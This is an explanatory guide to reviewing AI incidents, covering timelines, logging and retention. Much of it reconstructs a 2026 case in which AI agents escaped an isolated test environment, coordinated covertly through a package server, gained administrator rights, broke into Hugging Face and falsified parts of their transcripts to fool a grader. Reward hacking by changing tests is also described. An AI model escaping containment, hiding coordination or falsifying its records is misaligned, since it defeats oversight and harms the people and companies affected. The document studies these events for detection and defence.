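# Post-incident review for AI systems: reconstructing events, finding causes and improving detection

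## What a post-incident review is and why AI systems need a different kind

A post-incident review is a structured inquiry that an organisation holds after something goes wrong, to establish what happened, why, and what to change. Software engineers usually call it a postmortem. Aviation authorities, hospitals and computer security teams developed the practice over decades, and companies that build and use AI systems now use it too. Their reviewers try to find out what the system did, why it did it, why nobody stopped it sooner, and which changes would prevent a repeat or at least catch it earlier.

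### Basic terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, crossed a boundary that people had set for it, or failed in a way that needed a response. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official definitions and finds that they differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" require harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Three of the four incident categories in California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most advanced models, require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test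 meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The wide definition is more useful to a reviewer because a near miss can leave the same evidence as a disaster with far less harm. But Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

A contributing factor is a condition without which the incident would have been less likely, less severe or caught sooner. A monitor is an automated check on a system's activity that raises an alert or blocks an action. A baseline is the measured normal range of a quantity, such as complaints per day. Without one, nobody can tell whether twelve complaints in a day are a warning sign or normal.

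The AI systems discussed here mostly consist of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and limits. People call the combination an agent when it works through a task in many steps. A transcript is the stored record of one run: inputs, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs. The reasoning, which the model writes before it answers or acts, is called its chain of thought. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A transcript may end with the agent telling a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

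In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might change the tests instead of fixing the program.

### Where the practice comes from

*Annex 13* (2024) contains the International Civil Aviation Organization's current rules on accident investigation. Under these rules, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

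Software operations borrowed that attitude. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's first book on site reliability engineering (its name for keeping large online services running), traces the blameless postmortem to healthcare and avionics. A postmortem is a written record of the incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up actions. Blameless means that the writers assume everyone involved had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. Teams decide in advance what will trigger a postmortem. Common triggers are an outage that users notice, any loss of data, an engineer having to step in, a slow recovery, or a monitoring failure, which usually means a person found the problem first.

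Reviews avoid blame mainly to get better evidence. In his Kitchen Soap essay *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, the engineer John Allspaw lists what a review needs from the people closest to a failure: what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they assumed. Engineers who fear punishment leave those details out, so managers lose sight of how the work is done, which makes the next failure more likely. Allspaw also warns against stopping at "human error". The fuller account, which he calls the second story, explains why the action made sense to the person at the time.

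The *Postmortem Culture* chapter of a companion workbook describes a real Google outage. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers, and after a partial failure they ran the automated process again. This time the list of machines to wipe was empty, and the software treated an empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines". Within minutes it erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Spare capacity elsewhere meant that users saw only slightly slower service during the two days of repairs. Engineers then spent several weeks adding safety checks, which greatly limited the damage from a similar incident three years later.

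Computer security contributed the idea of incident response as a cycle. The 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-61, described four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which provided lessons for the next round of preparation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide's third revision, replaced that cycle. When NIST designed it, incidents were fairly rare and teams usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so waiting until the end to collect lessons delays improvements. The new model follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), and an "improvement" category collects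 lessons from all of them at any time.

Much of the revision's investigative advice applies to AI unchanged. Nelson and colleagues tell investigators to establish the sequence of events, look for systemic causes, and check other potential targets for signs of the same incident, because a superficial search can miss that it is still going on elsewhere. But all seven of their sample incidents involve an attacker, and many AI failures do not.

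### What changes when the failing part is a trained model

In the disk-erasing outage, an engineer could open the code and find the fault. A language model has no corresponding line to find, because training produced its behaviour by adjusting a vast set of numbers, and no single number encodes "pay the refund without checking the date". Reviewers have to work largely by experiment, changing one thing at a time and watching whether the behaviour changes. They also have to consider causes from months earlier, since behaviour that earned high scores in reinforcement learning may appear later in a product, where it is no longer scored.

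Those experiments are harder to interpret because the same input can give different outputs. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The same arithmetic makes rare faults hard to reproduce. If a model makes a certain mistake in 4% of runs, there is a 44% chance that 20 replays will all look fine (0.96²⁰), so 20 clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that it worked. A reviewer needs 74 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

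Quality can also fall without any error message. A crashed server returns an error, but a model that has become worse still returns fluent text and valid tool calls. Anthropic describes teams that can only guess whether users are right when they complain that an agent feels worse after a change. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. By Google's criteria, the monitoring failure alone could justify a postmortem in such cases. Conventional software can also fail without any component breaking, though with a model this is an everyday possibility. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, devote a chapter to safety engineering for major outages in which no single component fails.

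Many companies rent their model over the internet from a supplier, who can alter or replace it while the customer's own code stays the same. The customer's change log won't show this. The customer holds the conversations, the supplier holds the records of training and operation, and, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, no single party can see every sign of harm. Nelson and colleagues recommend putting incident disclosure into supplier contracts and monitoring outside services for departures from expected behaviour, and both recommendations apply directly here.

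The hardest adjustment is learning how far to trust a model's account of its own actions. A blameless postmortem depends on people explaining what they believed at the time. A chain of thought looks like the same kind of explanation, but it is weaker evidence because a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its action, or leave out the one that mattered. Reviewers therefore have to test the model's account against tool records and experiments. Human intuition also helps less than usual. Hochstein (2026) drew that lesson in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* from the agents behind the security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which pursued their goals by means that a human colleague would have considered unreasonable. Allspaw's warning about "human error" also applies to "the model hallucinated", since either phrase can end an inquiry too early.

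### The review as a loop

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure the records | Transcripts, logs, version histories, staff messages | A preserved body of evidence |
| Build the timeline | The records | Events in order, including missed chances to notice |
| Search for further cases | A precise description of the failure; older records | The number of cases and the date of the earliest |
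| Find the causes | Timeline, cases, experiments | Contributing factors, with evidence for each |
| Change detection and controls | The contributing factors | Monitors, baselines, tests and limits, with owners and deadlines |
| Check the changes | The incident's records; the altered system | Proof that the changes work, or a reason to go back |

In practice, reviewers don't follow these steps strictly in order. A search for further cases often changes where the timeline starts, and an experiment on causes may show that nobody kept a record that the next review will need. The fourth step refers to "factors" because an incident rarely has one cause, and Jason Hand's chapter *The Approach*, in *Post-Incident Reviews* (2017), calls the focus on a "root cause" shortsighted. Developers use a similar loop for routine improvement. In OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and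 Codex*, transcripts and feedback from people and models lead to tests and then to changes in the harness.

### An invented example: the refund agent

An online shop has a support agent that can pay refunds of up to $100 through a payment tool. Shop policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery. On Monday 2 March at 10:00, the product team shortens the agent's standing instructions because customers dislike its long replies. The old text told the agent to look up the delivery date before paying. The new text mentions the 30-day limit but omits the lookup. On Wednesday 11 March, an accountant notices that refunds are running high, and at 15:00 the team restores the old text.

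The reviewer first preserves the transcripts, the payment ledger, the delivery dates, every version of the instructions, and the supplier's record of which model version ran on which day. The reviewer uses the supplier's record to rule out a change of model. In the timeline, the first wrong refund comes after the edit at 10:40 on 2 March. The reviewer also finds a message from 5 March in which a support worker told a chat channel that the agent had just refunded a five-month-old kettle. Nobody replied, and the fault continued for six more days.

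The reviewer runs a simple query to compare every refund with its delivery date. Of the 1,800 refunds since the edit, 126 (7%) came too late to qualify. In the eight weeks before the edit, the same query finds 56 out of 11,200 (0.5%). So the agent was already paying a few late refunds, and the edit made them fourteen times as common. The shop now has a baseline rate for late refunds.

In many of the bad transcripts, the agent states in its chain of thought that the order is within the 30 days, but it never looked up the order and so had no date to check. To test whether the missing instruction explains this, the reviewer takes 50 late requests from the records and runs each one 20 times under each version of the text, with the payment tool disconnected from real money. The agent tries to pay in 30 of the 1,000 runs under the old text, 410 under the new text, and 28 under the new text with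 the one missing sentence added.

That establishes the technical cause of the rise, but other conditions let it do damage. The payment tool accepted any amount under $100 without checking the date. The shop tested its code before release but not the agent's instructions, which it treated as mere wording. Nobody was responsible for the chat channel, and the shop judged the product team on reply speed but judged no one on refund accuracy.

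Google's workbook recommends giving every action item an owner, a priority and a verifiable end state, and it criticises a sample postmortem that proposes to "make humans less error-prone". Telling the agent to be more careful would be no better. A payments engineer has until 18 March to make the tool check the delivery date and refuse late refunds. An analyst sets up an alert for the fifth attempted late refund in a day. The shop pays about 200 refunds a day, so the baseline predicts one late attempt a day, and chance alone would set off the alert about once in nine months. The 50 late requests become a regression test, which the product team must run before any change to the instructions or the model. The team adds 50 requests that the agent should pay, following Anthropic's advice to test both sides of a behaviour, because an agent that refuses everybody would pass the original 50.

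The analyst then runs the monitor over the records from March. It raises an alert at 16:20 on the day of the edit, after five wrong refunds instead of 126. An engineer puts the faulty text back into a test copy of the agent. The regression test fails, as it should, and the payment tool rejects every late refund. The chat channel still has no owner, so the reviewer keeps the review open.

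## The records a review depends on

The online shop's reviewer could explain the late refunds because every record still existed. With only the payment ledger, the reviewer could have counted the bad refunds but could not have traced them to one missing sentence in the agent's instructions.

### What to store for each run

To reconstruct a run, a reviewer needs all of the model's inputs and outputs, and the state of the software in between.

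| Record | Question that nobody can answer without it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model version | Did the supplier change the model? |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Did the instructions ask for this behaviour, or omit a rule against it? |
| User input | Did the user request the harmful action? |
| Sampling settings | Does a replay differ from the original by chance, or because it ran under other settings? |
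| Retrieved documents | Did the model invent a false statement or copy it from a source? |
| Memory (notes kept from earlier sessions) | Did something from last week cause today's action? |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent do, as opposed to what it reported? |
| Harness version | Did the model make the error, or did the software around it lose or garble something? |
| Configuration flags | Which users and runs had the faulty feature switched on? |
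| Permissions | What else could the agent have reached, and who gave it that access? |
| Change history | What changed shortly before the first bad run? |

Some of these records are easy to store in a form that later proves useless. A model name such as "latest" can refer to one version in March and another in April. Many harnesses assemble the system prompt from a template for each call, so the log should include the finished text. A web address doesn't preserve a retrieved page, because the page's owner may edit it the next day. If an agent overwrites the notes it keeps as memory, the reviewer sees only their final state and has to guess what they contained at the time. Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing memory systems for agents may not support an incident investigation.

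Sampling settings control how random a model's output is. The main one, temperature, affects how often the model picks a less likely next word, and a seed fixes the starting point of the random number generator. A reviewer who replays a run at a lower temperature may never see a rare error, and may wrongly conclude that someone has fixed it.

All eleven records are technical. Sidhu and colleagues add the organisational context: a company's documented safeguards, the risks it had accepted, and its procedures for approving changes and escalating concerns. In the refund case, the most informative organisational record was a chat message about a kettle.

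### Which records reveal which causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what a reviewer needs to test each possible cause. It adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. For AI agents, it sorts these causes into three groups.

System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and the harness, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the task and its surroundings. The task may be vague or conflict with other instructions. A tool may be unavailable or give the agent more access than it needs. Information may be missing or wrong, or an attacker may have planted it.

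Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did with all this, and the framework sorts them by the step that failed:

- observation, such as overlooking an input
- understanding, such as drawing a conclusion from too little information
- decision-making, such as putting the wrong goal first
- action execution, such as sending a tool a badly formed request

Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

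In the refund case, the shortened instructions were a system factor, and the payment tool that accepted any amount under $100 was a contextual one. The agent made an error of understanding when it said an order was within 30 days without having a delivery date. Each of these factors points to a different repair. Some factors fit two groups, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the group that makes a useful repair easier to see.

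They also divide the evidence into three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Their table, shortened here, lists the factors each kind of record can reveal.

| Category | Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | System prompts; logs of harness components | Yes | | |
| | User prompts; external information | | Yes | |
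| | Chain of thought; responses and actions; times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and access | Documentation and change logs; system artifacts such as harness code | Yes | | |
| | Settings (seed, version, temperature); access to the model, both mainly for reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information | Version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored user data, state, errors | | Yes | |

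Apart from what is needed to rerun the system, the only records relevant to cognitive errors are the agent's chain of thought, its actions, and the accompanying times and identifiers. Outsiders rarely get these records. Public incident databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they usually lack all three categories of evidence.

The table links records to factors too narrowly to be a guide to what a company can safely delete. It links user prompts only to contextual factors, but nobody can show that an agent misread a request without having the request. It also links tool errors only to contextual factors, although the framework's list of cognitive errors includes failing to respond to feedback from a tool.

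Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model and system version, redacted logs, and a description of the tools. The company should keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, and release them to investigators on request. It should also keep the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For severe incidents, investigators may also need access to the same version of the model in the same environment.

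The framework is a proposal, and its one worked case mainly shows how little outsiders can establish. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could name likely factors in all three of the framework's groups from public advisories, but they could not tell whether the assistant had failed to recognise the hostile instructions or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the chain of thought and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

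### Standards for logging

If every supplier names its log fields differently, a reviewer spends the first days translating between them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, aims to prevent this by defining common formats for operating data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover a single call to a model and recommend naming each span after the operation and the model requested. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* ext
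end the scheme to agents. Under these conventions, one conversation with the refund agent could produce a span for the whole run, containing a span for each model call and each use of the payment tool.

According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 of the conventions added tool definitions and tool call details, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieved documents. Version 1.41 made the tool's name required in tool call spans. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they were still in "Development" status and had no official release.

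This instability can mislead a reviewer searching old records. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field that identified the AI system with a new one for the provider. A search that uses only the new name will miss every record from before the upgrade, so a failure may seem to have started when the team updated its logging library. Teams can guard against this by storing the convention's version with each record. The conventions also leave open how much text to store and for how long, and Sidhu and colleagues find no standard monitoring requirements that would settle these questions.

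### How long to keep the records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC led OpenAI to the break-in. OpenAI then traced the activity back, and the earliest relevant event it found was from just over 90 days earlier, on 20 April at 07:59, when agents first wrote a file of their own to an internal store of software packages.

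The table applies several retention periods to OpenAI's published list of key events, on the assumption that a log deletes each entry as soon as the period ends.

| Retention period | Log reaches back to | Earliest key event still in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 19 June | 26 June: agents share a method of attack and gain administrator rights over the store |
| 60 days | 20 May | 26 May: agents reach the internet through the store |
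| 90 days | 20 April, 12:03 | 12 May: an agent leaves a message asking others for a file |
| 180 days | 20 January | 20 April: agents write the first file |

Logs kept for 90 days would have missed the first file by four hours. Logs kept for 30 days would have missed 14 of the listed events. The earliest remaining event would have been in a cybersecurity test on 26 June, and a reviewer might have blamed the test. The older records show agents leaving messages for one another in May during ordinary training, which suggests that the model brought the habit to the test.

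Repairs can destroy evidence, just as deletion schedules can. On 5 July, two weeks before the decisive alert, OpenAI took the compromised store offline, and it brought up a rebuilt one the next day. The responders had preserved the old store's storage, which contained the agents' first file and their first message to one another. It is safer to copy the data before making repairs, and to suspend automatic deletion as soon as anyone opens an inquiry, because records may otherwise be deleted while people investigate.

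Retention also limits how far back a baseline can go. The refund reviewer compared the faulty period with the eight weeks before it, so on 11 March the reviewer needed records going back to 5 January, 65 days earlier.

#### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs from "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to automatically record events over their lifetime that are relevant to spotting risks, monitoring after sale and overseeing the system in use. Article 12 specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric systems. It does not mention prompts, chains of thought or tool results, so a company might satisfy the wording with a log that could not be used to reconstruct an incident.

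Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. According to a guide to the Act by the software company Flux Point Studios, organisations that use the systems have the same six-month duty, and providers must keep technical documentation for ten years.

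None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are products, or parts of products, covered by existing safety law. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

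A six-month retention period would have been at least twice as long as the OpenAI case required. But the agents were running in an internal test, and one of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule written for high-risk products is therefore a poor guide to what records a developer should keep in its own laboratory.

#### The case for keeping less

Transcripts can contain medical questions, passwords and trade secrets, and the longer they are kept, the more a thief could steal. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection, because attacks can reverse it, according to research cited by Sidhu and colleagues. Company policies that Ezell and colleagues consulted in May 2025 said that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. The longer period does little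 for a review of a failure that went unnoticed for three months, because records more than 30 days old would already have been deleted under the default. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that a company can extend for an investigation, and a longer default where harm is more likely, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. Storing different parts of the record for different periods would ease the conflict further. The refund shop could delete conversation text after 90 days and keep a short entry for each payment for a year, with the time, order number, amount, model version and instruction version. A reviewer could still use those entries to date the first late refund and count the rest. However, the chain of thought would be gone,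 and the shop would need a reason to keep the order number, which would still count as personal data.

### How far the records can be trusted

A complete log can still be false. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them. METR writes that the agents altered "outputs in our actual transcripts," while OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see."

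Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a separate record that the agents could not touch. METR's account makes that uncertain. The agents wanted to fool an automated grader that they believed would read their transcripts. OpenAI ran no such check in this test, but METR guesses that such a check would have used the same kind of transcript METR received, which contained the false entries. OpenAI's statement also covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed. METR did not set out to verify OpenAI's claims, and neither document reconciles the two statements.

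The 7% figure is based on at least 96 transcripts, and every falsification METR found in them was a small, obvious test. METR saw no agent use the method on a large scale to reach a further goal. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because the count came from an automated search that missed some cases the researchers knew about. Subtler falsification would also be harder to find, but METR doubts that it missed much, since it would expect to have found cases of moderate severity too.

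The tampering was detectable partly because the agents altered one part of the record and left another alone. METR found them uninterested in altering their chains of thought, where they discussed the tampering openly, and their preparations also remained visible in the transcripts. Reviewers can't count on agents leaving such evidence. These agents were targeting a grader rather than a human investigator, but an investigator who reads the same transcript sees the same false entry.

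Gaps in the records were more common than falsehoods. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, often because its environment had reset and wiped the latest entries. They also lacked times for individual actions. METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible way to contain it, but it removed the "access to the model" that Ezell and colleagues list as one means of reconstructing events.

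METR could estimate the size of the gaps because it also had a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. OpenAI collected the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights where the board was stored and could probably have edited the board. METR thinks material changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

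Logs should be kept outside the agent's reach. A process that the agent cannot control should write them to storage that accepts new entries but no edits, using credentials that exist nowhere in the agent's environment. This last condition is easy to overlook, but on 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

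Important actions also need a record from the system they act on. For the refund agent, that system is the payment company's ledger. If the ledger shows a payment that the transcript doesn't, money has moved and the transcript is wrong. OpenAI confirmed its link to the break-in in a similar way, by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident, and had found OpenAI's server name during its investigation.

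## Reconstructing the timeline

Once the records are secure, the reviewer can build a timeline that shows which change came before the failure, how long the failure lasted, and when somebody could have stopped it. An error of even an hour or two can lead the reviewer to investigate the wrong change.

### Building a timeline step by step

The first step is to reconcile the clocks, because each system stamps events with its own, and they may differ in accuracy or time zone. Suppose the refund shop is in New York and its payment company keeps its ledger in California time. The shop's change log records the edit to the agent's instructions at 10:00. The first wrong refund happened at 10:40 in New York, but the ledger shows 07:40. A reviewer who merged the two logs without converting the times would conclude that the fault came before the edit. The remedy is to convert every time to UTC, the world's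 reference time, keep the original value beside it, and check each clock against an event that two systems both recorded. Dates also need converting, because they can differ between time zones. When OpenAI's responders deleted an administrator account that an agent had created, it was 00:55 on Monday 20 July in UTC but still Sunday afternoon in San Francisco.

Sometimes individual events have no timestamps to align. METR's transcripts from the Hugging Face incident gave only approximate start and end times for each run. The researchers looked for messages where an agent saw the time, for example after running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times of the messages in between by counting them. If an agent saw 14:00 at its 100th message and 14:20 at its 140th, the estimate for its 110th message would be 14:05.

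The method was tested by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat overstates the accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had close neighbours. METR expects errors of hours in some sparse stretches and near the start or end of a run. These estimates can establish the course of a day, but not which of two agents acted first if their estimated times are seconds apart.

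The reviewer then picks anchor events whose times are firmly established, such as a software release, a restart or an automatic alert, and places events with less certain times relative to them. For example, an engineer who has forgotten the date of a conversation may still remember that it came after the outage.

Merging the sources is safest when their records share an identifier, such as an order number, a credential or a server name. Matching by time alone can join two unrelated events, or count one payment twice because two systems logged it a minute apart.

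Each entry also needs a source and a grade of certainty. A simple scale separates what a machine recorded, what the reviewer reconstructed from other records, what the reviewer inferred, and what somebody remembers. For example, OpenAI's agents posted on a German wiki in May and June 2026, but an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024. Another AI-generated summary, in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), puts the start in May 2023. A reviewer who copied either date without noting its source would have trouble tracing the mistake later.

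A timeline should list what happened and what each person knew at the time in separate columns. On 5 March, the shop's support worker knew about one case, involving a kettle, and nobody yet knew about a pattern of late refunds. A timeline that mixed events with knowledge would make the silence in the chat channel look like a decision to ignore the pattern.

The last habit is to date every correction and leave the old entry visible. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that revisions to public accounts would be a sign of failed reporting only if they were made silently. Dating corrections and keeping old entries preserves a record of what an organisation believed, when it changed its mind and why.

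### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The 2026 incident is the fullest public test of these steps. Unless otherwise noted, the facts and times below come from OpenAI. All times are in UTC.

The agents worked in OpenAI's research environment, in containers meant to isolate them from one another. They got their software from an internal package server, and many of them shared a single login to it. On 20 April, agents wrote their first known file to the server. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. While looking for a way around the block, the agent also wrote a file to the package server.

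On 12 May at 17:06, another agent in training left a note on the server asking others to upload a protein database file it was missing. From the next day, more agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The shared login allowed them to write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw.

On 26 May at 18:24, agents first used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, partly with the help of information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI does not identify the team or describe any response.

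*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to this chronology, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent research model on 11 June, which could read notes left by earlier models. This model was later responsible for most of the break-in.

By late June the setting had changed from training to testing, and agents were taking ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. On 26 June at 20:15 they used another flaw in the package server to gain administrator rights. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need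 to stop.

The agents' activity overloaded the package server, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and opened a security incident. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. At 01:16 on 6 July, they brought up a rebuilt server without the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

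At 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached the public internet again. The repair had blocked only one of several routes. A new message board soon appeared on the rebuilt server, and METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The compromise of Hugging Face itself began on 11 July at 04:38, when one of its production servers returned confidential settings to an agent. Twenty-six minutes later, working credentials from that server were on the board. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level control across several of the company's computing clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 dataset servers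 and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 700 agents took part, according to METR. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know which one. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected.

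On 19 July at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with the package server. Nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face. While responders investigated, agents took control of the machine running the server at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34 an agent solved its assigned test problem. Responders began stopping the runs three minutes later.

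On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and established that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. It reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family by 23 July, but later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Measuring the intervals

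OpenAI's table of events gives exact times for the ends of the main intervals.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First outside access to the alert that led to containment | 26 May, 18:24 | 19 July, 12:03 | 53 days 18 hours |
| First release of Hugging Face's confidential data to that alert | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Rebuilt server online to renewed outside access | 6 July, 01:16 | 8 July, 00:06 | 1 day 23 hours |
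| Alert to the start of stopping the runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The first interval, about 54 days, depends on what counts as outside access. OpenAI lists 26 May as the day agents began using the package server to reach arbitrary outside hosts, but it lists the first request to an "arbitrary destination" on 4 June. The interval is 45 days if counted from 4 June and 90 if counted from the first file on 20 April. A reviewer should therefore state the start and end events beside every interval, because readers may otherwise compare "54 days to detect" with figures counted from a different event.

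"To detect" would also be the wrong label. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem three times before the alert that led to containment.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed | Time left before Hugging Face lost data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board; forbidden internet access | No response described | About 45 days |
| 27 June | Network scanning, traced to a test; the message board | Advice that the test need not stop | About 14 days |
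| 5 July | An administrator-level break-in on the package server | A rebuilt server; tests resumed on 7 July | 5 days 9 hours |

The table suggests that the problem lay in how people responded to the signal, since the sensors worked on 27 June and people then judged that the activity could continue. A team that looked only at the 54 days might miss this and buy more sensors. Unlike a single duration, each row gives a reviewer a decision to examine, including who saw the signal, what else they knew, and whether they had the authority to stop the run.

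Security teams often track the mean time to detect an incident, but averaging loses even more detail. If a company catches nine incidents within an hour each and a tenth after 54 days, its mean is about five and a half days, which is not close to the detection time of any of them. The mean would also be about the same whether staff saw the tenth incident early and let it continue or nobody saw it until then, although the two cases need different fixes.

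The days in the last column are chances to intervene, but intervening would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. Agents got past the repair of 6 July in less than two days, so stopping one run on 27 June might only have delayed them. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The evidence for these signals also comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Press coverage, such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), relies on the same technical report. The dates agreed for METR's review began on 26 June, and its researchers saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. They did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded.

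### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face had the other half of the evidence. Its staff could see what the intruder did on their servers, but not who had sent it. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts had helped flag the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents and stated that the company did not know which model powered them.

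The staff had more than 17,000 logged events to put in order, too many to read by hand. They first tried commercial AI models, but the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one.

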